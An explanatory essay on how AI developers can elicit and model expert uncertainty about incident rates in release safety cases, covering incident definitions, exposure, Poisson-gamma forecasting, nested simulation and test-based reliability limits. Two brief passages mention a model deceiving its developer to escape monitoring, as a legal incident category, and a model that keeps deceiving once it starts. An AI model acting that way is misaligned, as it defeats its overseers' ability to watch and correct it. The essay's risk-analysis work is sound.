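# Eliciting expert uncertainty about AI incident rates in release safety cases

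## What a release safety case has to estimate

Before releasing a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, a developer has to decide whether it is safe enough, and part of that decision is a forecast. Suppose a company plans to release a new model to the public in January, and its board asks how many serious incidents the model will cause by the end of December. The company must estimate the number from test results, the records of its earlier models and the judgement of people who know the field, and it must state how far off the estimate could be. One way to make this estimate is structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for obtaining, recording and combining experts' probability judgements. The result can serve as evidence in a document called a safety case.

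### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases entered formal use in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough". The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope states the conditions under which the safety case holds, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are running. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

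The developer normally writes the case, since it knows the system best. A separate team inside the company or an outside auditor reviews it, and then the company's leadership or a regulator decides whether to release the system. Developers who sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, commit to writing a very similar document, called a Model Report, before release. It must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would stop holding.

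Researchers still disagree about whether safety cases suit AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 survey, leaves open whether they are the right approach for a technology that changes so fast. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those available then. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers write the case too late, to justify releasing a finished model, whereas engineers in other industries build it up from the first design decisions onwards. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of how its makers designed it, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the evidence.

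None of these critics expects a safety case to promise zero incidents. Feakins and colleagues define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and they use "residual risk" for whatever remains after the designers have removed or reduced what they can. Somebody has to decide whether to accept that remaining risk or pay to reduce it further, and they need to know how large it is to decide sensibly. A typical objective defines "safe enough" numerically with a risk threshold, a level of risk fixed in advance above which the developer should not release the model without further safeguards. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a yearly probability of one in ten million of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

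Developers do not yet have to give a numerical incident rate. The European code requires them to estimate probability and severity, but allows answers such as "moderate" or "unlikely". Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to rely on broad wording or on capability thresholds, which are limits on what the model can do in tests. Two readers can agree that an incident is "unlikely" while one has in mind an incident every two years and the other an incident every fifty. A board that approves a release on that basis does not know what rate of incidents it has accepted.

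### What a rate has to specify

The board's question is too loose to answer until the company defines what it is counting. An incident is an event of a defined kind and severity in which a released model causes or contributes to harm, but two current rulebooks define these events differently. Signatories of the European code must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, property or the environment within fifteen. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a single death is a "critical safety incident" only if it follows from loss of control of the model or from unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A death after months of harmful conversations with a chatbot would therefore count under the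 European code but probably not under the Californian law. The Californian definition also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is harmed.

Words for severity vary just as much in meaning. The Californian statute sets the threshold for "catastrophic" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. Buhl and colleagues use the word for harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths.

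Exposure is the amount of use over which the company counts incidents, measured in units such as sessions or years of deployment. The incident rate is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure. A model with a rate of one incident per 10 million sessions should cause about five incidents over 50 million sessions and about fifty over 500 million. A forecast of incidents in the first year therefore also requires a forecast of usage.

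Public statistics on AI incidents often leave out exposure, meaning how much AI was used. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and treats the rise as a sign that deployment is moving faster than safety work. Because usage also rose, the counts cannot show whether any given use of AI became more dangerous. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to account for usage. They built an index of incidents from news reports, lawsuits and company disclosures, and an index of usage from user numbers, message volumes, computing volume and business spending. Incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and usage by roughly 350%, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by more than 80% between 2023 and 2025.

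This reversal is striking but fragile. The incident index mixes real harms with misuse that companies blocked, it covers only three years, and Trout and colleagues state that it gives no absolute rate. The size of the fall also depends heavily on the choice of numerator and denominator. Publicly reported incidents per dollar of business spending on AI dropped to 8.7% of their 2023 level. OpenAI's content-moderation actions per ChatGPT message, which can be compared over only one year, dropped to 87.5% of their 2024 level. Anyone who quotes an AI incident rate has made such a choice, and experts on a panel who choose differently will disagree for no good reason.

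The definition must also specify the safeguards and the period covered. The same model will have one rate if people can reach it only through the company's monitored service and another if anyone can download it and strip out the protections. The period matters because what is being assessed keeps changing. Buhl and colleagues' example of a safety case allows for one year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to tools, after which the developer must write a new case. The European code generally requires a fresh report on a company's most capable models at least every six months. A usable version of the board's question might be: over the twelve months after release, with access only through the company's service and the misuse filter on, how many deaths per 100 million sessions should the company expect the model to contribute to?

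### Total and added risk

Even that version is ambiguous, because some of those harms would have happened anyway. It could mean the total rate, which counts every incident in which the model played a part, or the added rate, which counts only the increase over what would have happened without the release. For example, a fraudster who drafts letters with the new model might have drafted them with an older model, or by hand. The added rate can be negative if the new model replaces something worse.

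Whether a safety case needs to estimate the total risk or the risk compared with the alternative depends on its objective. Buhl and colleagues note that a common objective for a self-driving car is to be at least as safe as a human driver, which is a comparison with the alternative. The fictional robot maker in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) already has an adequate safety case for human-written code, so its safety team examines only the new ways to fail that an AI coding agent introduces. A threshold on deaths, by contrast, may apply to the total.

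An estimate of added risk also needs a stated baseline. The Californian statute excludes risk from information that people can already find in substantially similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI systems that includes frontier models. A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. A developer measuring added risk for its own purposes might well include the rival's chatbot in the baseline, which would produce a lower figure. Whatever the baseline, experts' estimates of added risk are harder to check than their estimates of total risk, because after release the company can count the incidents that occurred but not the ones that would have occurred without the model.

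### Chance and ignorance

Even with the question fixed, the answer is uncertain, both because outcomes depend on luck and because the underlying odds may be unknown. A fair die lands on six one time in six on average, and studying it further will not help anyone predict the next roll. Over 600 rolls, though, the luck mostly evens out, and the number of sixes will almost always fall between 75 and 125. A bent coin is different because it favours one side by an unknown amount. Even odds on heads may be a reasonable bet before the first toss, but 600 tosses could bring 50 heads or 550, because every toss shares the same bias and repetition does not cancel it. Studying the coin does help, since an observer will have a fairly good idea of the bias after the first hundred tosses.

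A forecast of incidents contains two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance and remains even for someone who knows the rate exactly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and evidence can reduce it. Even if the company knew that its model causes two serious incidents a year on average, one year might bring none and another five. But the company does not know whether the average is two or twenty, and that uncertainty does not average out over millions of users, because the same unknown rate applies to all of them.

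More testing, or a release to a small group first, can narrow epistemic uncertainty, but the company can only deal with chance by lowering the incident rate or preparing for a bad year. Chance also makes the outcome harder to interpret, since a year without incidents is weak evidence of a low rate if a much higher rate could easily have produced the same result.

Ignorance is the larger part of the uncertainty about AI. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, contrasts AI with computer intrusions, which happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics. Tests may indicate that a model that has begun to deceive keeps doing so 85% of the time, but experts don't know when a model would begin. Lohn also concludes that a single probability is the wrong tool. Suppose an observer has seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. The observer knows that at least one face in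 six has a star, would guess one in three from the visible faces, and can't rule out as many as four in six. A single number for "the probability of a star" doesn't show which of these the observer meant.

The usual remedy in work on incident rates is to ask experts for a range of values with probabilities attached, so that less certain experts can give wider ranges. This answers much of Lohn's objection, but perhaps not all of it. An expert who knows almost nothing still has to give precise probabilities, and missing evidence can produce the same wide range as conflicting evidence. Experts' reasons therefore need to be recorded alongside their numbers.

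### Reading an expert's distribution

A probability distribution is a list of possible values together with how probable each one is. When the unknown value is a quantity in a model, such as the incident rate, the list is a parameter distribution. Suppose an expert has 100 points of probability to spread over the new model's yearly rate of serious incidents, and places them like this:

| Incidents per year, on average | Points of probability |
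|---|---|
| 0.1 (one in ten years) | 5 |
| 1 | 30 |
| 2 | 35 |
| 5 | 25 |
| 40 | 5 |

A quantile is the value that the rate has a stated probability of not exceeding. The 50% quantile, or median, is 2 here because the running total of points, counted from the top of the table, first reaches 50 in that row. The 95% quantile is 5. A credible interval is a range that, in the expert's opinion, has a stated probability of containing the true value. The range from 1 to 5 is a 90% credible interval, with 5 points below it and 5 above.

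The mean, which is the average of the values weighted by their probabilities, is about 4.3. That is more than twice the median, and nearly half of it comes from the 5 points on forty incidents a year. A board that saw only the median would plan for two incidents, and the credible interval alone would not show that the expert considered a disaster possible. For rare and severe harms, the far end of the distribution often matters most, but it is also where the expert has the least evidence.

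All these figures describe the incident rate. The number of incidents in the first year is more uncertain, because chance adds to the expert's uncertainty about the rate.

### Why developers ask experts

An airline can estimate the failure rate of an engine from years of flights with the same engine. A new AI model has no record of its own at the time of the release decision. Its predecessors' records may mislead, because the new model can do more and people therefore give it different work and more authority to act alone. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk, estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete unaided doubles about every four months. They conclude that statistical models built on past losses will always lag behind the systems in use. An insurer has a business interest in other ways of judging risk, but the reasoning also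 applies to developers, because by the time they have a year of incident data on a model, they have replaced it.

Tests before release provide only part of the information a safety case needs. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate, and that behaviour in the laboratory may not carry over to other settings. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) works through a copyright example in which the model fails on about one in a hundred prompts that try to trick it into infringing. To estimate yearly losses from that rate, someone must also estimate how many queries arrive in a year, what share of them are such attempts, how often a failure leads to a claim, and how much a claim costs. Several of those figures lack good data.

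A developer that doesn't ask experts for the missing figures will end up using its own staff's guesses, often without writing them down. The European code lists expert interviews and panels among the sources a developer can draw on, and Buhl and colleagues include expert judgement among the types of evidence in a safety case. Experts can offer a view on how much of the old record still applies, for example whether a new safeguard will hold once thousands of people try to break it, or whether a doubling in capability will change what criminals attempt. They may be wrong, and the people asking them may have no quick way to find out.

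## Theory: a random count and an uncertain rate

Analysts use a two-level model to turn an expert's distribution over the incident rate into a forecast of the number of incidents. The lower level describes how much the yearly number of incidents would vary by chance if the rate were known, and the upper level describes the expert's uncertainty about the rate.

### From a rate to a count

For the lower level the usual choice is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of every possible count when incidents occur independently of each other at a steady average rate. Let λ (lambda) stand for the yearly incident rate and N for the number of incidents in one year. If the rate is λ, the probability of exactly n incidents is

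P(N = n | λ) = e^(−λ) × λⁿ / n!

The vertical bar means "given", e is a constant equal to about 2.718, and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, with 0! equal to 1. At a rate of 0.5 a year, the chance of a year without incidents is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. The chance of exactly one incident is half that, about 30%.

The upper level is the parameter distribution over λ. Analysts often use a gamma distribution, a family of curves over the positive numbers with two settings, a shape a and a scale b. Its mean is ab and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is ab². A large shape gives a hump around the mean, while a shape below 1 puts most of the probability close to zero and leaves a long tail of high rates. The gamma is popular largely because it gives simple formulas when combined with the Poisson and when updated with incident data. It may not be the right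 curve for AI incident rates, and a computer can do the same calculation with any other.

The predictive distribution combines the two levels. For each possible rate, it takes the Poisson probability of n incidents, multiplies it by how probable that rate is, and adds up the results:

P(N = n) = ∫ [e^(−λ) λⁿ / n!] × [λ^(a−1) e^(−λ/b) / (Γ(a) bᵃ)] dλ

The second bracket is the gamma curve, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Collecting the terms in λ leaves λ^(n+a−1) × e^(−λ(1+1/b)). That is the outline of another gamma curve, and the area under it is Γ(n+a) × (b/(1+b))^(n+a). Putting this area in place of the integral gives

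P(N = n) = [Γ(n+a) / (Γ(a) n!)] × (1/(1+b))ᵃ × (b/(1+b))ⁿ

Statisticians call this the negative binomial distribution. The chance of a year without incidents is (1/(1+b))ᵃ. If the model gets t times as much use, the same formulas hold with bt in place of b.

### Two panels with the same average

Suppose two expert panels assess the same model. Panel A is sure that the rate is 0.5 a year. Panel B holds a gamma distribution with shape 0.25 and scale 2, so its mean is also 0.5, but the panel is far from sure. It thinks the rate is as likely as not to be below 0.09, which is one incident in eleven years, and it sees a 7% chance that the rate is above two a year. The formulas give these forecasts for the first year:

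| Incidents in the first year | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 76% |
| 1 | 30% | 13% |
| 2 to 4 | 9% | 9% |
| 5 or more | 0.02% | 2% |

Panel B knows less than panel A, yet it gives a lower chance of at least one incident, 24% against 39%. Its chance of five or more incidents is over a hundred times higher than panel A's.

To see why in a simpler case, suppose a panel thinks the model is probably harmless, with a 90% chance that the rate is zero and a 10% chance that it is five a year. The mean is again 0.5, so the expected number of incidents is the same as panel A's. But this panel expects either no incidents or several. It sees only about a 10% chance of any incident, because one can occur only if the rate is five, but a 6% chance of five or more.

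The same effect is milder for panel B. The chance of at least one incident is already 39% at a rate of 0.5, so raising the rate to 5 can't increase it by much more than a factor of two. The high rates in panel B's tail therefore don't make up for the probability it places near zero. By contrast, the chance of five or more incidents rises from about 0.02% at a rate of 0.5 to 56% at a rate of 5, so even a small probability of a high rate accounts for most of it.

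The safety case's objective therefore determines which panel's forecast is more reassuring. Panel B's is more reassuring if the company has promised its regulator a year without incidents, but far less reassuring if the company has only enough staff to handle four incidents. A board that asked each panel only for its best estimate of the rate would get 0.5 from both.

### Splitting the variance

The variance of the count shows how much of the uncertainty comes from each level. A general rule of probability says that the total variance is the average of the variance within each possible rate, plus the variance between the averages that the different rates produce. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, so both are λ, and for one year of exposure the rule becomes

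Var(N) = E(λ) + Var(λ)

where E means the average. The first term is chance and the second is ignorance. Panel A has a variance of 0.5, all of it from chance. Panel B has 0.5 from chance and 1 from ignorance, so two thirds of its uncertainty would disappear if somebody told it the true rate.

With t times the exposure, the variance is t × E(λ) + t² × Var(λ), so the squared term soon dominates as usage grows. If the company sells ten times as much access as planned, both panels expect five incidents. Panel A's standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 2.2, so it can plan for a number near five, but Panel B's is about 10.

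The squared term arises because every deployment has the same unknown rate. Suppose a hundred companies each account for a hundredth of the model's use, and that once the rate is fixed, incidents at one company have no effect on incidents at another. Panel B must still treat their counts as correlated, because a high rate would raise the expected count at every company. The correlation between any two companies is only about 0.02, too small to notice by comparing them, but the 4,950 pairs together contribute almost 1 of the total variance of 1.5. An analyst who treated the companies as independent would put the chance of five or more incidents at about 0.02%, almost exactly panel A's answer, instead of 2%.

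Ignorance can make random events depend on each other, and an analyst who mistakes that ignorance for randomness may miss the dependence. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, an article on structural engineering, considered this the more important reason to keep track of the two kinds of uncertainty. Touzet and colleagues found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between the probabilities of different events. A developer's customers all run the same model behind the same safeguards, so a weakness that an attacker finds at one company is usually present at all the others.

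### Simulating the two levels

In practice the rate rarely comes as a single neat curve. It may be the product of several uncertain quantities, such as the number of people who try to misuse the model, the share who get past its safeguards and the share of those who go on to do harm. Analysts then replace the formulas with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates probabilities from a large number of random draws. A two-level simulation for panel B would run as follows:

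1. Draw one rate at random from the panel's parameter distribution.
2. Keep that rate fixed and simulate 10,000 years, drawing the number of incidents in each from a Poisson distribution.
3. Record the results the board cares about, such as the share of years with at least one incident and the share with five or more.
4. Return to step 1, draw a new rate, and continue until there are 1,000 rounds.

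The outer loop draws a rate in each round, and the inner loop simulates years at that rate. This gives 1,000 estimates of each probability, one for every rate drawn. In half of panel B's rounds, fewer than about 8% of the years contain an incident. In about 7% of the rounds, more than 86% do. The average over all rounds is 24%, which matches the formula.

An analyst can merge the loops by pooling all 10 million simulated years. *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson, 2012), a study of nuclear plant components, calls the pooled result a "hybrid" and says it suits a decision-maker who does not care about the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty. The pooled years give the correct predictive distribution, including panel B's 2% chance of five or more incidents, but they no longer show where the 2%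 comes from. About nine tenths of it comes from rounds with a rate above two a year, while in a typical round five incidents in a year practically never happen. The 2% therefore mostly reflects a small chance that the model is bad, and further testing might settle whether it is. More testing would waste money if the 2% came from bad luck with a well-understood model.

A worse kind of merging draws a fresh rate for every simulated year. This doesn't affect a one-year forecast, but it makes a two-year forecast wrong because the model's rate carries over from one year to the next. In panel B, the chance of two years in a row without incidents should be 67%, since a model with no incidents in the first year probably has a low rate. Drawing a fresh rate each year gives 58%.

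The analyst must decide which variables go in which loop, and the results can depend heavily on that decision. The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* demonstrates this with a leaking pipe. The time to a leak is the time until a crack starts plus the time the crack takes to grow through the wall, and both vary at random. The researchers ran 100 outer and 100 inner trials with the starting time in the outer loop, then repeated the simulation with the growth rate in the outer loop. The average probability of a leak was the same both times, but the upper and lower bounds around it were very different. The bounds reflected only the variable in the outer loop, and were not real confidence limits on the probability of a leak.

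Unwin and colleagues got a similar result with a model of cracked welds. They reclassified the inputs in several ways and concluded that the findings a decision-maker would rely on are generally unlikely to hold when the classification changes.

The Waterloo researchers advise using nested loops only when the outer quantity is a parameter of the distribution in the inner loop. The Poisson-gamma model meets this condition because λ is a parameter of the Poisson distribution. A fuller model of AI misuse may not meet it. For example, the number of skilled attackers next year could go in either loop, because it is unknown now but would also vary from year to year even if experts understood perfectly what attracts attackers.

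### The dispute over the distinction

The two-level approach owes much to nuclear engineering. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) tried to settle a long dispute about the meaning of probability by using a separate word for each side's meaning. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a degree of belief. Someone who gives a horse a 63.2% probability of winning is as confident that it will win as they are of drawing one of the first 632 coupons from a well-mixed basket of 1,000 numbered coupons.

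An analyst who distinguishes probability from frequency can state a probability for a frequency. A person asked how likely the next coin toss is to come up heads answers with one number, but when asked what share of 10,000 tosses will come up heads, the same person answers with a curve showing how likely each share is. Averaging the curve gives the number, but the number is not enough to recover the curve. Kaplan and Garrick concluded that describing risk requires a family of curves, which can show, for example, that the analyst is 90% confident that damage of a certain size happens no more than once in a thousand years. They accepted that a decision-maker can reduce the family to one figure, but warned that this loses a great deal of information.

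They also held that two rational people with the same evidence must reach the same curves. Panels rarely test this, because their members have different evidence and interpret the shared evidence differently.

In "The concept of probability in safety assessments of technological systems" (*Science*, 1990), George Apostolakis accepted the two levels but treated probability in both as a degree of belief. The lower level was a model of the physical world, and the upper level expressed what the analyst knew about that model's parameters and assumptions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes a similar view in a training lecture, *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*. According to the lecture, all uncertainty is epistemic on the subjective view, and the random part of the model is a useful way to include the analyst's understanding of the process. In its example of a crack in a weld, the local condition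 of the metal is a matter of chance if the weld is picked at random from a plant, but an inspector could in principle measure it for a particular weld.

Whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatory depends on who is modelling it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. Two competent analysts with different budgets could therefore classify the same uncertainty about a weld differently.

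In *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a National Academies panel reviewing a US method for assessing earthquake hazards raised a more practical objection. An analyst can treat earthquakes in a region as random events, or can model individual faults whose number, position and stress nobody knows. Both models give about the same average hazard, because the analyst knows equally little either way. But the fault model contains much more epistemic uncertainty, so its median and other quantiles are very different. A decision based on the median would therefore depend on an essentially arbitrary choice of model.

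The same thing can happen with AI incidents. Suppose a panel C claims to know exactly how the model fails. It believes that somebody publishes a way around the safeguards every 3.6 years on average, and that each publication leads to a cluster of 1.8 incidents on average. If it also believes that cluster sizes follow a logarithmic distribution, its forecast for the first year is identical to panel B's at every count. Both panels give a 24% chance of at least one incident and a 2% chance of five or more. But panel C's uncertainty comes entirely from chance, while two thirds of panel B's comes from not knowing the incident rate.

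A strict subjectivist would say that the difference doesn't matter, because a single decision about the first year needs only one probability for each outcome. A company buying insurance that pays out on five incidents should pay the same price whichever panel it believes. The National Academies panel illustrated this with a coin toss. The uncertainty is aleatory before the toss and epistemic once the coin has landed under somebody's hand, but no sensible person would change their bet.

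This holds for a single decision, but a release usually involves several, and the company can learn between them. A year without incidents would cut panel B's mean rate by two thirds, to about 0.17, but leave panel C's at 0.5. The company therefore has reason to pay for more tests or start with a small group of users if it relies on panel B's estimate, but not if it relies on panel C's.

The earthquake reviewers accepted an exception of this kind. They argued that if the average hazard will stay the same over the life of a project, the decision should depend on the average alone. If the estimate may change, the possible changes matter too, because an owner whose estimate rises above the legal limit may have to rebuild an expensive structure, while an owner whose estimate falls gains little. A developer that has to withdraw a model from thousands of customers is in the same position as the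 owner who has to rebuild. Data on a new AI model begin to arrive within days of release, so its estimated rate will almost certainly change.

A developer must then decide how much of this analysis is worth doing. In *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, Paté-Cornell (1996) set out six levels of treatment. At the first level, analysts only identify hazards. At the second they assume the worst case, at the third a plausible upper bound, and at the fourth a best estimate. The fifth level produces a single probability distribution over outcomes, like the forecasts in the table above, and the sixth produces a family of distributions that shows the epistemic uncertainty separately. She noted that the full analysis can be complex and costly, and discussed when it is justified. A developer that could tolerate the worst case can stop early. One whose estimate is close to its risk threshold, and which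 could still delay the release or run more tests, has good reason to do the sixth-level analysis.

### Interval probabilities

Panel B's gamma curve is itself a strong claim. For example, it implies a 1.7% chance that the rate exceeds four a year, and few experts could defend choosing that figure over 1% or 3%. Some researchers would let experts give an interval probability, which is a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator who says that a model has between a 25% and a 50% chance of giving inaccurate information, instead of a 40% chance. This means the evaluator thinks inaccurate information is at least as likely as two heads in two tosses of a coin and at most as likely as one head in one toss.

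Intervals can also describe the rate. If a panel will say only that the rate lies between 0.05 and 2 incidents a year, the chance of at least one incident in the first year is between 5% and 86%, and the chance of five or more is between practically zero and 5%. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) recommend such bounds to engineers who have little data, but they point out two drawbacks. The bounds don't show which values inside them are more plausible, and the method has no built-in way to narrow them when new data arrive. The second drawback is serious for a developer that expects a stream of incident reports after release.

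Lohn prefers a different pair of numbers, Belief and Plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence that an event will happen, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it will not. For a star on the partly hidden die, Belief is one in six and Plausibility is four in six. Two experts may both put the probability of a catastrophe at 25%, one with strong evidence on both sides (Belief and Plausibility both 25%) and the other with almost none (Belief 0.1%, Plausibility 99.7%). Lohn cautions that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on a probability, particularly after an analyst has combined the judgments of experts who contradict each other.

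All these methods are hard to use when somebody has to decide. If the company's limit on the chance of five or more incidents is 1%, the board can't tell from an interval of zero to 5% whether a model meets it. The board can act on the upper end, which would block almost any new model about which little is known. Or it can pick a point inside the interval, but then it is using a single probability after all, without doing so openly. Still, when the interval crosses the limit, the board can see that its decision depends on something the experts would not commit to. It could not have seen that from a single figure of 2%.

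A reasonable compromise is to keep the gamma model and run it with every curve the panel considers defensible. Suppose panel B cannot choose between its original curve and one with shape 1 and scale 0.5, which has the same mean. The second curve gives a 0.4% chance of five or more incidents, against 2% for the first. The panel can report both figures and explain what they depend on. Wilson and colleagues recommend rating the knowledge behind any estimate as strong, moderate or weak. A board could use such a rating to decide how much weight to give the higher figure.

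### Harms that nobody has listed

A deeper objection is that the experts may not know what they are assigning probabilities to. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model used by insurers, in which the number of harmful events follows a Poisson process and each event causes a loss of random size. To use it, an analyst has to say how large the losses might be, which requires some idea of what could go wrong. In medicine this is usually possible. If a new drug might damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, so only its probability is in doubt. *Dark Speculation* argues that many of the worst events advanced AI could cause have never happened and no one has thought of them, and that people tend to assume future events will be no worse than past ones.

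Critics of nuclear power had made the same complaint about reactor studies in the 1970s, and Kaplan and Garrick offered two replies. One was that every alternative to building a reactor also has unlisted dangers, so the complaint is not a reason to prefer one option over another. This reply works less well for AI releases, because the alternative to releasing a new model is often to keep selling the old one, and a year of use has already revealed many of the old model's unexpected dangers.

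Their other reply was to add a category called "other" to the list of scenarios and give it a probability like the rest. Nothing in this category has happened yet, or it would be on the list, and that is always some evidence about its probability. For a reactor that resembles hundreds of others, decades without such an event are considerable evidence. A new AI model has no comparable history, and if weaker models never caused a certain kind of harm, that may only be because they weren't able to.

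Carpenter and colleagues propose to shrink the category of unimagined harms by writing scenarios and having insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Their model is a US terrorism insurance programme that asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a specific street corner in Atlanta. The writers and underwriters should be independent of each other and repeat the exercise regularly, so that they keep imagining new harms. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to restrain panic as well as complacency, since a vague fear may look much less likely once somebody has to spell out each step. But the detail could also make a fear look more likely, because people often find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less probable. However many scenarios the writers produce,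 nobody can tell how many remain, and the researchers accept that their method cannot remove the problem entirely.

The wording of the question can help somewhat. If the board asks how many deaths the model will contribute to by any route, the experts don't have to list the routes, and deaths from an unforeseen one will still count. But they still have to allow for such routes in their distributions, and a small allowance can change the forecast greatly. Suppose panel A, which is confident of a rate of 0.5 incidents a year, adds a 1% chance that an unforeseen route causes another twenty a year. Its mean rate rises only from 0.5 to 0.7, but its chance of five or more incidents in a year rises from 0.02% to about 1%. Nearly all of that 1% comes from the unforeseen route, the part of the forecast for which the panel has the least evidence.

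## Counts from tests before release and incidents after it

Panels A and B started from assumed distributions, but a developer also has data on how often its models fail. These data come from tests before release, and from monitoring and incident reports afterwards. A few thousand tests are enough to rule out a high failure rate, but ruling out a rate of one in ten million takes so many tests that developers need other evidence as well.

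### What a clean test record rules out

Suppose a developer runs n test sessions and sees no failures. If each session fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very close to e^(−np). The usual upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3, so

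p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n test sessions without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 10,000 clean sessions the limit is 3 in 10,000, so the model could still fail 300 times in a million sessions. A limit of one in 10 million takes 30 million clean sessions, and a single failure in that many sessions would raise the limit by more than half, to about 4.7/n.

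The limit means that any rate above 3/n would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time, not that p is below 3/n with 95% probability. An analyst who began by treating every value of p as equally plausible would conclude that p is below about 3/n with 95% probability, but one who had good reason to expect a dangerous model should be less confident of that.

Measuring the rates of the rarest failures would take an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software whose probability of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. Software at that limit would run for about 10 billion hours between failures on average, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see the first. Testing 10,000 copies at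 once would shorten the expected wait to 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut in which engineers fix each fault as they find it and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% between the first fix and the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that only claims of relatively modest reliability have scientific support.

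AI developers can test faster than aircraft engineers because they can run thousands of sessions at once. Butler and Finelli allowed for fast testing, and calculated that software handling one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. But they pointed out that someone must also decide whether each output is correct. With AI, this is often harder than running the tests. If an automated grader detects only half of the real failures, n tests with no recorded failures support an upper limit of 6/n on the failure rate instead of 3/n.

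Faster testing doesn't help with a threshold as low as Buhl and colleagues' one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. By the rule of three, showing directly that a model meets this threshold would take 30 million years of full-scale deployment without such an event. A developer can only test for more frequent events that would have to happen first, such as the model giving usable help to an attacker, and then estimate how often they would lead to the deaths.

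### Adding a few prior beliefs

Besides its test results, the developer knows how it built the model and how earlier models behaved. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results by starting from a prior, the probability distribution an assessor assigns to the incident rate before seeing the results. Few assessors can honestly specify a whole distribution, so conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced for safety-critical systems, requires only a few beliefs about the rate. The analyst considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) presents this method as a protection against dangerously optimistic claims.

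Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a model fails at most once in a million sessions, and says nothing more. Before any tests, the worst prior consistent with this statement puts 90% probability on a failure rate of exactly one in a million and 10% on certain failure. The model then passes 10,000 tests, which rules out certain failure. The worst prior now puts the 10% on a rate of about 105 failures per million, which is high enough to raise the expected failure rate but low enough that a model would still pass all the tests about a third of the time. Under this prior, the expected failure rate after testing is 4.9 per million.

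That figure is an average, so it isn't directly comparable with the upper limit of 300 per million from the rule of three. It also depends heavily on the assessor's 90% confidence. With 50% confidence, the same tests would give 29 per million. Ten times as many clean tests would reduce the original figure to 1.4 per million, but no amount of testing could reduce it below one per million, because the assessor expressed no confidence in a lower rate.

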